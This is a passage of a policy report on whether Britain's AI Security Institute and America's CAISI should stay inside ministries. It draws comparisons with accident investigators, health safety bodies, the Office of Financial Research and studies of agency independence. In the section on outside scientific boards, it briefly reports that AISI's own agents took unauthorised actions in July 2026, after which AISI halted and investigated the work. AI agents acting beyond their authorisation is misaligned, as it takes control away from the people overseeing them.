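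None of these estimates fits a team of 250 that moves as a whole. AISI needed no new buildings or board, and it brought its own HR and finance staff. The largest cost of the move is probably lost time. If the move reduced AISI's output by a tenth for six months, it would waste about £3 million of a £60 million budget, enough to pay 28 researchers £105,000 each for a year, before pensions and tax. The actual loss could easily be half or double that.

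Such costs can also continue long after the announcement. In May 2026, almost two years after the Government Digital Service joined DSIT, the department still gave IT changes from reorganisations as one reason for a £125 million increase in its budget for digital work, without giving a separate figure for them. Eight weeks later, the Prime Minister moved the service to another department.

### Easy to move and easy to close

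AISI's record so far supports the case for embedding. It has survived two changes of prime minister, one of which also changed the governing party, and the abolition of its host department. It moved closer to the head of government, and within about three months the Treasury promised it a sum equal to two years of its existing budget. The timing suggests the move helped, although the same announcement included £295 million for other security programmes, including work on disease and cyber attacks. AISI may have benefited mainly because ministers had become more worried about AI.

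AISI could have lost its funding after Labour took office in 2024. That August the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because it said they had never been properly funded. AISI kept its money. In November Peter Kyle said the government would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, but no such law followed. A unit can do well without legal protection when, like AISI, it is relatively cheap, already has staff and results, and works in a field where both main parties want Britain to lead.

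However, the fact that three prime ministers chose to keep AISI is evidence of political support, which a fourth could withdraw. The July 2026 decision took a few days and needed no consultation with Parliament, the companies or AISI's staff. Burnham could have used the same procedure to divide AISI among the intelligence agencies and the business department, or to close it and let its senior researchers' two-year contracts run out. Opponents would probably have learned of either decision on the day it was announced.

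The centre of government is also a less stable place for a unit than it appears. Prime ministers put new priorities there and later move them out to make room for others. The Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign purchases of sensitive British companies, moved from the business department to the Cabinet Office in 2023, when Sunak created DSIT. In July 2026 it returned to the business department's successor, as one of several teams that the Cabinet Office moved out to "slim down the centre of government". AISI moved to the centre in the same reorganisation. The screening unit's work is based on an act of Parliament, so some minister has to employ people to do it, whereas no law requires anyone to test AI models.

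A change of government can alter a unit without closing it, as happened with CAISI. The new administration rewrote CAISI's remit, and the unit has struggled to keep a director. By 2026 it was also far smaller than AISI. Part of the gap existed from the start, because Sunak gave the British taskforce £100 million before the American institute had any money of its own, and it widened as Congress kept giving the American unit an amount meant for an organisation in its first year.

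A founding law would have solved only some of CAISI's problems. Congress could have required the Commerce Department to keep a testing unit and given it a separate budget line, which would have made cuts easier to see. But Congress would still have decided the amount each year, and a president could still have neglected the unit by leaving its posts empty. Britain's AISI had no founding law either, but it received far more money because successive governments wanted it to grow.

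## What happened to other technical bodies inside ministries

AISI and CAISI are only three years old, so their records cannot show how a founding law, an independent income or a fixed-term director would affect them. Accident investigators, a health safety body and a financial research office have had these protections inside or beside a ministry, some for decades.

### Accident investigators in the Department for Transport

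Britain's Department for Transport contains three branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents. Like AISI, they sit inside a larger department, but laws protect their investigations.

The rail branch is the newest. After 31 people died in a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, the judge who led the public inquiry recommended an independent investigator. Parliament created one, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, through the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*. Section 7 requires the branch to investigate every serious railway accident, try to determine the cause and report to the Transport Secretary, so a minister cannot cancel an investigation to avoid embarrassment. The branch leaves blame to the police and the courts. Its inspectors can enter railway property without the owner's consent.

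Ministers keep some control over the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. Section 9 of the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003* lets the Transport Secretary make regulations about how the branch conducts investigations, and the department pays for its work. But The National Archives' catalogue entry *Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) Website* describes the branch as "functionally independent", with a chief inspector who reports on accidents directly to the Transport Secretary. Findings therefore do not have to pass through the officials who manage rail policy.

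The law also protects what witnesses tell investigators. A driver who expects a prosecutor to read the interview has good reason to say nothing. A legal review for the RAC Foundation (2018), a motoring research charity, considered whether Britain's roads needed a similar branch and discussed keeping that branch's evidence out of criminal and civil cases. The courts have mostly upheld such protection. In 2016 the High Court overturned a coroner's order to disclose the cockpit voice recording from a helicopter crash in Norfolk. That year the court also let the police have cockpit film from the Shoreham air show crash, but not the pilot's statements to the air branch.

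The branches have criticised organisations that belong to their own department, which is good evidence that an embedded unit can publish findings unwelcome to its host department. In 2022 the rail branch reported on a derailment at Carmont in Scotland that killed three people. It found that a contractor had not built a drain as designed and that Network Rail, the track company the department owns, had not noticed. In 2023 the marine branch reported on the deaths of at least 27 people in a small boat in the Channel. It concluded that a lack of aerial surveillance had hampered the response of the Coastguard, which is part of one of the department's agencies.

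AISI's work on incidents with AI agents resembles accident investigation fairly closely, because in both, specialists reconstruct what a complex system did and recommend changes. Pre-deployment testing is less similar. A train crash is public, so people would notice if no report followed, but only a few officials and company staff would know that a planned test of an AI model had not taken place. The air branch is also backed by an international convention that requires member states to keep accident investigations independent, and AI testing has no equivalent treaty. The inspectors can demand evidence, whereas AISI has to stay on good terms with the companies that supply its models.

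### The American board that left its department

The United States tried a similar arrangement with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and gave it up. Congress placed the board inside the Transportation Department when it created the department in the 1960s. The board was independent in law but relied on the department for money and administrative support. In 1974 Congress made it a separate body. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress reasoned that no agency could investigate accidents properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The board had to examine the rules and practices of transport regulators, and its conclusions might embarrass them or their officials.

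A recent disaster had given Congress reason to worry. In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended design changes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which belonged to the same department, let the manufacturer make improvements voluntarily. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris and 346 people died.

The board had published the right warning while it was still inside the department, so its position had not silenced it. The regulator had failed to act, and separation did not give the board the power to force the regulator to act. But the 1974 law required the Transportation Secretary to answer the board's recommendations in writing, which made them harder to ignore.

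Congress also protected the board's leadership. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms (NTSB). By law, the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, well over a year before his term was due to end. The other members stayed and the board continued to investigate accidents. CAISI has a single director, so a similar dismissal there would leave the unit without a permanent head.

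The British branches have managed without legal separation from their department partly because career specialists run them. American presidents fill the top posts in most agencies with political appointees, so an investigative body inside an American department is at greater risk of interference from its superiors. On this comparison, CAISI needs legal separation from its host department more than AISI does.

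### England's health safety investigator

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, England's health safety investigator, was deliberately modelled on the air accident branch. It started work in 2017 as part of NHS Improvement, which was a poor choice of host because it oversaw the hospitals whose failures the new branch investigated. The branch had no founding act of Parliament and could not promise that a court would keep a nurse's or doctor's evidence confidential.

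Parliament fixed both problems in the Health and Care Act 2022. The act created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a separate statutory body that opened in October 2023. HSSIB can require people to provide information, and the act restricts disclosure of what they tell it. It makes recommendations but does not regulate or punish hospitals.

This independence was short-lived. In 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government found that too many organisations were making safety recommendations to the health service, and proposed moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government announced legislation in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026, two years and seven months after HSSIB opened. The equality assessment for the *Health Bill* confirms that ministers need an act of Parliament to abolish HSSIB.

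Clause 59 of the Health Bill would move the work of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) into the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) explains that the CQC would keep nearly all of HSSIB's powers and put an "internal wall" between the investigators and the regulator. HSSIB (2026) publicly accepted the plan but called the separation from regulation "central to preserving the trust" of patients, families and staff.

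The CQC itself told MPs that the merger would create a conflict of interest. Patient Safety Learning reported that the CQC described a case in which its regulators would ask a court to admit an investigation report as evidence and its investigators would argue against them, putting the CQC on both sides. Internal separation can stop regulators from opening investigators' files, but hospital workers may not trust it, and both teams would still have the same chief executive.

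A Commons committee debated the clause on 7 July 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* records amendments that would have put an operationally independent committee in charge of the investigators' work and required ministers to fund it adequately. Ministers were asking Parliament to abolish HSSIB, but it was still a statutory body that July and remains one until an act abolishing it takes effect.

HSSIB is probably the closest British parallel to a testing unit that relies on candour. An AI company that gives AISI deep access to its safeguards takes a risk much like that of a doctor who describes a mistake to HSSIB. AISI would gain authority if the government put it inside a regulator that can fine AI companies, but developers would have more reason to reveal only what the law required. HSSIB's history also shows how briefly a founding act can protect a body in Britain, where a government with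 a majority in the Commons can usually repeal one.

### The Office of Financial Research

The American body most like CAISI is the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a group of economists and data specialists who look for risks building up in the financial system. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set it up inside the Treasury through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Like CAISI, it studies a fast-moving private industry, needs staff who could earn much more in that industry, and cannot order a company to change its behaviour. Its first director, Richard Berner, had been chief US economist at Morgan Stanley (GARP, 2026).

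On paper, the OFR had much better protection than CAISI. Its director serves a six-year term and does not have to clear testimony to Congress with anyone else in government. According to US Treasury budget documents, fees on certain large banks and other financial companies fund its work, so it doesn't depend on Congress voting it money each year.

None of this prevented deep cuts, as the staff figures show. The first three rows are for US fiscal years.

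| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| 2017, as planned in early 2016 | 255 |
| 2017, actual | 219 |
| 2019, estimate | 140 |
| Start of 2025 | 196 |
| Early 2026 | About 100 |
| Planned by May 2026 | 70 |

The US Treasury's *Office of Financial Research*, a budget summary from the Obama administration, included a plan for 255 staff at the office. The first Trump administration proposed to shrink it instead. The office's costs fell from $89.2 million in 2017 to an estimated $75.3 million in 2019, or 16%, and staff numbers fell by 36% (US Treasury). *Trump administration cuts staff at financial markets watchdog*, a Reuters story published by Lincoln Daily News in August 2018, reported that employees had known since January that jobs would be cut.

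The office partly recovered under President Biden, then lost about half its staff in 2025. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reported that the Treasury wanted to cut the office to 70 people by 15 May 2026. That would bring the total cut since January 2025 to about 64%, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026).

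The fees protected the OFR's budget from Congress but not from the Treasury. The director sets the budget in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, and the government can collect less from the banks if the office plans to spend less. Berner left at the end of 2017, about a year before his term ended, and a Treasury official became acting director. After that, everyone deciding how large the OFR should be worked for the administration that wanted it smaller. The cuts could not save taxpayers money, because banks paid for the office. *The Trump Administration Is Quietly Slashing Financial Stability Funding*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made this objection to the first round of cuts.

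The OFR still exists because its opponents could not repeal its founding law. In 2017 a bill to abolish the office passed the House but failed in the Senate, and Senator Ted Cruz tried three times to end it. A later government could rebuild the office without asking Congress to create it again, but a new team would need years to recover the knowledge lost when more than 100 people left. If Congress gave CAISI a founding law like the OFR's, it should expect similar results under an administration that disliked the unit's work.

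### How long insulated agencies last

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) examined whether agencies last longer when Congress limits the President's control over them, using data on 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 250 of them, or 59%, and the median agency had lasted ten years.

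Lewis counted a major reorganisation as a termination, even if another agency took over the work, but did not count a simple change of name or host. By this definition, AISI and CAISI have both survived so far. He excluded research institutions, so his results apply less directly to a laboratory than to a regulator or an administrative office.

Lewis's main model predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime from its legal features, holding constant its type of work, its size and whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it was created. The exponential of a feature's coefficient is the factor by which that feature multiplies the expected lifetime. For example, the coefficient for creation by statute is 0.49, and e^0.49 is about 1.6, so an agency created by statute lasts about 60% longer than a similar one created by the executive. The table gives this factor for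 five features, along with Lewis's own estimates of survival.

| Feature | Lifetime multiplied by | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 4.1 | Nearly 60%, against 20% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Law limits how many leaders may come from one party | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
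| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | About a third as high |

The budget result is the most relevant to CAISI, whose budget request passes through NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House before it reaches Congress. The result for boards is surprising because people who want to make a body independent often begin by giving it a board. Lewis suggests boards may be easier targets because they have a reputation for being slow and inefficient. Boards whose members have fixed terms and come from both parties do much better.

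The evidence on fixed terms is weak. The estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and passes only the loosest of Lewis's tests for statistical significance. This matters for anyone designing a director's contract, and also for Lewis's explanation of why insulated agencies survive. He argues that they survive because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, but they could also survive because they are harder to abolish. Fixed terms and party limits do not make abolition harder, so if they lengthen an agency's life, his explanation gains support. However, the stronger result, for party limits, is based on only 23 agencies that had them, and Lewis assumed rather than measured that insulated agencies produce policies closer to Congress's wishes.

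An agency's risk of termination in a given year also rises by 65% when the presidency passes to a different party from the one that held it at the agency's creation. CAISI went through such a change in its second year.

Lewis's findings probably apply less well to Britain, because an American president usually needs both chambers of Congress to repeal a law, while a British prime minister normally commands a majority in the Commons. Swedish evidence also suggests that insulation can backfire in a parliamentary system. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* follows every Swedish central government agency from 1960 to 2014. Agency heads all serve fixed terms, so a new government inherits people its opponents chose, and a minister who cannot replace a head can reorganise the agency instead. Agencies were considerably more likely to be terminated when an ideological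 opponent of the government had appointed the head.

### Which legal protections reduce political influence

An agency can survive for decades while following ministers' wishes closely, so its lifespan is a poor measure of its independence. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2013) tried to measure independence by recording 50 features of the laws governing 321 US federal agencies and using a statistical model to combine the relevant ones into two scores. One score reflects limits on whom a president can appoint or dismiss. The other reflects limits on political review of an agency's decisions, such as having its own income, being able to go to court without the Justice Department, or being exempt from White House checks on its rules and budget. Both scores average about zero, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

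| Agency | Limits on appointments | Limits on political review |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 0.37 | −0.75 |

NIST is close to the average on both of Selin's scores. The NTSB differs from NIST mainly in freedom from review. Review was also where CAISI was most vulnerable in 2026, when officials reportedly asked it to take down an announcement and pause its reports. CAISI did not exist when Selin collected her data, but it would probably score below NIST because it has no statute of its own and therefore none of the protections she counted.

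Selin checked her scores against a survey in which nearly 2,400 senior federal officials rated political influence over their agency from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). She could match 86 agencies to the survey. Officials reported less White House influence in agencies with more protection from review. Each extra point on that score went with a rating about 0.26 lower, so the gap between NIST and the NTSB would correspond to a rating about 0.8 lower for the NTSB. Limits on appointments made no clear difference.

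Appointments may still matter despite the second finding. As Selin points out, a president who has already put loyal people in charge has little need to interfere, so the staff under them may notice no pressure. The timing of her data is also a weakness, because the officials answered the survey in 2007 and 2008 but she took the legal features from the 2013 edition of the federal code. Congress may have changed some agencies' laws in between.

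### Whether separate agencies perform better

*Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2015), a study of 20 countries, found that those with more semi-autonomous agencies had lower public sector output and efficiency. Governments have often justified moving work out of ministries by promising better performance, and Overman and van Thiel concluded that their results refuted the economic case for creating such agencies.

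Overman and van Thiel's method is too broad to settle the question for a single testing unit. According to Cingolani and Fazekas (2019), in *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, they counted the agencies in each country and measured value for money by dividing a score for government performance by the share of national income that the government spent. If two countries both score 6, but one spends 40% of its income and the other 50%, the first gets 0.15 and the second 0.12, although the second may simply pay higher pensions. An accident investigator and a tax office each count as one agency, however different their work.

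Studies of individual agencies give mixed results. Cingolani and Fazekas describe research on 13 Quebec agencies that became more efficient over ten years, though the gains shrank over time. A study of 44 executive agencies in South Korea found that more freedom over staff and money was associated with worse performance, while targets and outside assessment were associated with better performance. *The effects of agency reform in Europe* (Dan, 2013) reviewed European studies and found improvements in how agencies worked, but 46% of the studies also raised concerns about fragmentation, coordination or stability.

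### Governments choose which bodies to protect

Governments do not grant legal protection at random, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Members of Congress tend to insulate an agency when they care about its subject and distrust the President. Such an agency has powerful supporters from the start, and they might have kept it alive without legal protection. If so, insulated agencies will live longer on average even if insulation has no effect.

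Lewis tried to meet this objection by controlling for divided government at an agency's creation. He also repeated his analysis with other measures of political conflict and with separate controls for each year of creation, and his conclusions stayed the same. These controls account for conditions that affected every agency created at the same time, but not for how much Congress cared about a particular subject, which would affect both the law it wrote and its willingness to defend the agency later.

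The same difficulty could explain Overman and van Thiel's negative result. A government with a badly run public sector has more reason to experiment with new agencies. Researchers would then find poor performance where there are many agencies, even if the agencies were helping.

Comparing one body before and after a change of status avoids some of the problems of comparing different bodies, because its subject and much of its staff stay the same. But governments usually change a body's status when something else has changed too. Congress separated the NTSB in the year of the Paris crash, when attention to air safety was unusually high. England's health investigator gained legal independence and new powers on the same day, so nobody can say which of the two improved its work.

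Cingolani and Fazekas came closer to isolating the effect of separation. They used records from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016 to compare public bodies' purchasing as governments turned some of them into agencies. On average, value for money improved by 2.8%, worth €1.7 billion over the decade. Older agencies accounted for most of the gain and recent ones barely improved, so a testing unit that became a separate body might wait years for any benefit. The researchers chose purchasing because very different organisations all do it and record it, so they can be compared fairly. However, the prices a separate body pays would not show whether it reports unwelcome scientific results more frankly.

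## Safeguards for an embedded unit and the alternatives to embedding

A government can protect its AI testers without moving them out of the department. Most safeguards need only a published document or a new contract, so ministers could adopt them within weeks and their successors could drop them just as quickly. Safeguards written into law take longer to create and are harder to remove.

### Agreements between the unit and its department

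The Treasury requires every British executive agency and arm's-length body to have a framework document, which divides decisions between the body and its department. AISI is a directorate and does not appear to have one. The most useful clauses for AISI would let its scientists choose their methods and decide how to word their findings, while ministers set broad priorities. The document could also require ministers to write down and publish any instruction about a particular test or report.

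British ministers already accept a similar rule on spending. An accounting officer who thinks a plan is improper or poor value can ask the minister for a written direction. The minister can still insist, but the direction goes to the public auditor and the government normally publishes it. If CAISI had worked under such a rule, a public record would show who told it to stop publishing.

A department can rewrite a framework document, and a unit that is legally part of the department cannot sue to enforce it. The document is useful mainly because MPs can hold a minister to a published promise. The Defence Secretary has issued a charter of this kind to the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates the British armed forces' safety from inside the Ministry of Defence. A charter for AISI could also cover its dealings with Parliament. When AISI finally answered the Business and Trade Committee's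 July request for a meeting, it offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs were unavailable.

Service agreements do the same job for HR, legal advice and IT. The host might promise to decide on requests for unusual software within ten working days, or to give the unit a lawyer who does not also advise the officials negotiating with AI companies. The OBR already buys HR and finance services from the Treasury. A busy department can miss its targets without penalty if the unit has no other supplier, so the agreement should let the unit buy a service elsewhere when the host is late.

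### A director with a fixed term

A director with a fixed term of several years can publish an unwelcome result with less fear of losing the job. The term gives little protection unless the minister also needs a stated reason, such as misconduct, to end it early. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term but can be dismissed without a stated reason, and James Comey was in his fourth year as director when President Trump dismissed him.

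Under a 2011 act, the Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. AISI could include part of this protection in its director's contract, which would be firmer than the three-year expectation in its 2026 advertisement. But the director is a civil servant, so the department could still move them to other work, or break the contract and pay compensation.

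A fixed term with protection against dismissal would have done little for the two directors CAISI lost. According to the Commerce Department, Collin Burns had not yet started, so a fixed term would have covered him only if it began on the day the department announced his appointment. Chris Fall resigned, and a rule against dismissal cannot stop a director from resigning under pressure, although Congress could require every departing director to testify in public.

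### A deadline for publishing

Specialists inside a ministry can control publication, as statisticians in British departments do under a code of practice based on a 2007 act. The department's chief statistician decides when figures come out and announces the date in advance, and ministers normally see the figures no more than 24 hours before everyone else. The Cabinet Office could apply similar rules to AISI's reports without new legislation.

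The deadline would have to suit AI testing. For a model that anyone can download, AISI might have 60 days from the end of the test. For a closed model, the period could start when the company releases it. The company would see a draft so it could correct mistakes and protect its secrets, but it would have no veto. Some companies might still share less, because they could no longer count on the government to keep an embarrassing result private.

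The duty needs an exception for security, and the design of that exception largely determines whether the duty is effective. One precedent is Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports, but the committee must state in each report that material has been removed. However, the committee cannot publish until the Prime Minister has cleared the text, which can delay publication for months. It sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the report was not published until July 2020, after a general election. The security check on a testing unit's reports would therefore need its own time limit.

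A minister could cancel a publication policy at any time. A statutory duty would be much stronger, particularly in the United States, where courts can order an agency to take a specific step the law requires.

### Money, access and outside scrutiny

AISI has a multi-year budget but no line of its own in the spending plans that Parliament approves. A line like ARIA's would let MPs see a cut, although the Treasury could still cut the budget at its next spending review. If Parliament voted on the line separately, ministers would also need Parliament's approval to add money, which would be slow if a company unexpectedly offered a model for testing. In the United States, Congress lets NIST spend "up to" $10 million on CAISI, so NIST could spend less. Changing "up to" to "not less than" would protect CAISI better.

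A right of access to the head of government would let a director deliver a warning without clearing it with the host department's officials. AISI has had this access in practice, as de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the Prime Minister showed, but it depends on who holds which job. AISI could have the right without staying in the Cabinet Office, since the Government Chief Scientific Adviser has long advised prime ministers from an office that belongs to an ordinary ministry. A prime minister can always ignore the advice, but a written rule could require a reply within a month and let the director send the warning to a parliamentary committee if none came.

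A register of conflicts of interest records staff's shares, former employers and outside jobs, and managers use it to decide who may test which company's models. Whitehall departments already publish some senior officials' outside interests. AISI's entry for its vice-chair, Jade Leung, would be simple, since the Cabinet Office announced her part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution along with her appointment. Deciding when a declared conflict is too serious is harder. The permanent secretary can normally permit one, as happened when ARIA's chair accepted a job at Anthropic. In its letter about that case, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too large to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions. A useful register would state in advance which conflicts are too large, and would also list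 the department's own agreements with the companies.

An outside scientific board could review a unit's methods and check whether its published summaries match its results. NIST has a statutory advisory committee that covers all its work, and AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had a board that included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ministers or agency heads usually choose the members and can ignore their advice. Even so, a board would have been valuable after AISI's agents took unauthorised actions in July 2026. According to Narayan, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated itself and published the results. That was a good response, but an investigation by outside scientists would have been more convincing. Board members would need security clearance to see the most important tests, which would limit who could serve.

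### The EU AI Office

The European Commission put its testers inside a large department and gave that department legal powers. It created the AI Office in January 2024 within DG Connect, its directorate-general for digital policy. One of the office's original five units worked on AI safety, and others worked on research, innovation and AI for the public good. The office therefore combines promotion and testing, as DSIT did.

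The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. Companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

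AISI can do none of this, but it may still see some models earlier than the Commission does. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are strongest after release. AISI's voluntary agreements are most useful before then. A company may also be more careful about what it shows the AI Office, because the same organisation could fine it.

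The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so a new Commission president could move the staff to another department but could not abandon the task without changing the law. But the office has no separate legal existence, and its director has no special protection from reassignment. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. The Commission selects the panel and decides how to respond, but officials would find a written warning from their own experts hard to ignore.

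### Units in Asian institutes and universities

Japan, South Korea and Singapore put their testers in organisations that already employed technical staff. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation that supports the computer industry and runs national IT examinations. The agency employs its own staff outside the civil service and can sign contracts in its own name. Several ministries help direct the institute's work. The economy minister sets the agency's objectives and appoints its head, so the government can influence the institute without giving its scientists orders.

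South Korea's institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. Its researchers have colleagues with relevant skills and do not need to build their own administration. However, the laboratory also develops AI, so the institute could have to assess its own host's technology. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The institute therefore has a legal basis, but the minister is free to close it.

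Singapore placed its institute furthest from the ministry. Nanyang Technological University opened its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million from public bodies, and the government made it the national AI safety institute in 2024. University researchers normally expect to publish their work, and an official who wanted to stop them would have to rely on the funding contract. The government can still decline to renew the funding. A university team is also likely to have less access to secret intelligence and to ministers.

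None of these three countries is home to the leading Western developers, and their institutes have published fewer tests of unreleased frontier models than AISI has, so it is hard to tell how well their arrangements would work under the pressure that CAISI faced in 2026.

### Britain's unfinished plan for a statutory institute

British ministers once intended to give AISI the legal protection it lacks. Three weeks after the July 2024 election, Kyle told Parliament that a planned law on the most powerful AI models would put the institute on a "statutory footing" with "a permanent remit", and he promised to consult on the proposals soon (Kyle, 2024, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*).

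Parliament could have put the institute on a statutory footing without moving it out of DSIT, by giving a team inside the department a permanent legal task, as it did for the rail accident investigators. Tech Monitor reported that Kyle went further in November, telling a *Financial Times* conference that the bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, independent of DSIT, and turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quotes his aim of giving it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

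Kyle tried to reassure companies that the change would not burden them. *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reported in December that developers would face no tougher conditions on safety testing than under the voluntary code. In January 2025 the government repeated the plan for AISI and again promised to consult shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

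The plan then faded, and the bill has not appeared. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, treated the institute's change of name in February 2025 as part of a turn towards growth, and noted that the government's main AI plan a month earlier had scarcely mentioned safety. When asked in October 2025 about binding powers for AISI, the government pointed to existing regulators.

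Ministers sounded more willing to legislate in the autumn of 2026. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. His example arguably supports giving AISI stronger powers, since the 1833 act let inspectors enter factories and AISI cannot demand to see a model. The measures the Cabinet Office announced the same day concerned cyber defence and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, not AISI's legal form.

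In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The government's response so far is discouraging. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that American and Chinese companies build most such models, so a British law might only cut Britain off from them. He said this after a week of warnings about AI from the Prime Minister and MI6 (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*).

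Reynolds's objection is a reasonable argument against compulsory testing, but it does not apply to AISI's status. An act that made AISI a separate body with a duty to publish would require nothing of OpenAI or Anthropic. Kyle had put the two changes in one bill, so doubts about binding the companies probably also delayed AISI's independence. Ministers could separate the two changes. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, recommended something close to this in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which proposed an independent, technical arm's-length body that does not regulate.

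Separation would still take time. The government introduced ARIA's bill in March 2021, and the agency did not formally exist until January 2023. AISI's supporters might want to copy the part of ARIA's act that prevents ministers from using their power to dissolve the agency until ten years after the act passed. A later Parliament could repeal that restriction, but it would have to do so openly.

### American proposals for CAISI

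In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering two ways to give CAISI a legal basis, according to Transformer. The more modest was the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June. It would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted more money, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI had about $15 million that year, including a temporary $5 million loan from a federal technology fund, so the bill would double the $10 million it had without the loan.

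The Great American AI Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was more ambitious. The draft would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private auditors, and frontier companies would have to use one but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most Democrats' support because it also restricted state AI laws, and Obernolte and Trahan began trying to pass it in pieces.

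Neither sum would be guaranteed, because Congress authorises spending in one law and normally provides the money in another. Legal status would stop an administration from simply closing CAISI and might help it recruit. It would not keep CAISI's reports public unless the law also required publication. Congress has little time left to pass these versions, which will otherwise lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

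The smaller bill would also order a study of CAISI's position, including whether it should be a standalone agency within Commerce. Because Commerce's mission is economic growth, some members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War (formerly Defense) Department. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons scientists and powerful computers, which would help with classified tests. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so CAISI would have a different conflict of interest there.

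Other proposals would leave more of the work to private bodies. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, suggested that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president could dismiss a federal official more easily than the head of a private body. But brokers pay for FINRA, and an AI version funded by the industry would be less independent of the companies than CAISI is.

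### Trump v. Slaughter and protection from dismissal

People who want an American testing body to be independent often propose a commission whose members the president can dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court made such a commission much harder to establish on 29 June 2026. The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

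In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it on his behalf. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal.

Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, and Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that their members probably now serve at the president's pleasure. A few exceptions survive or remain undecided:

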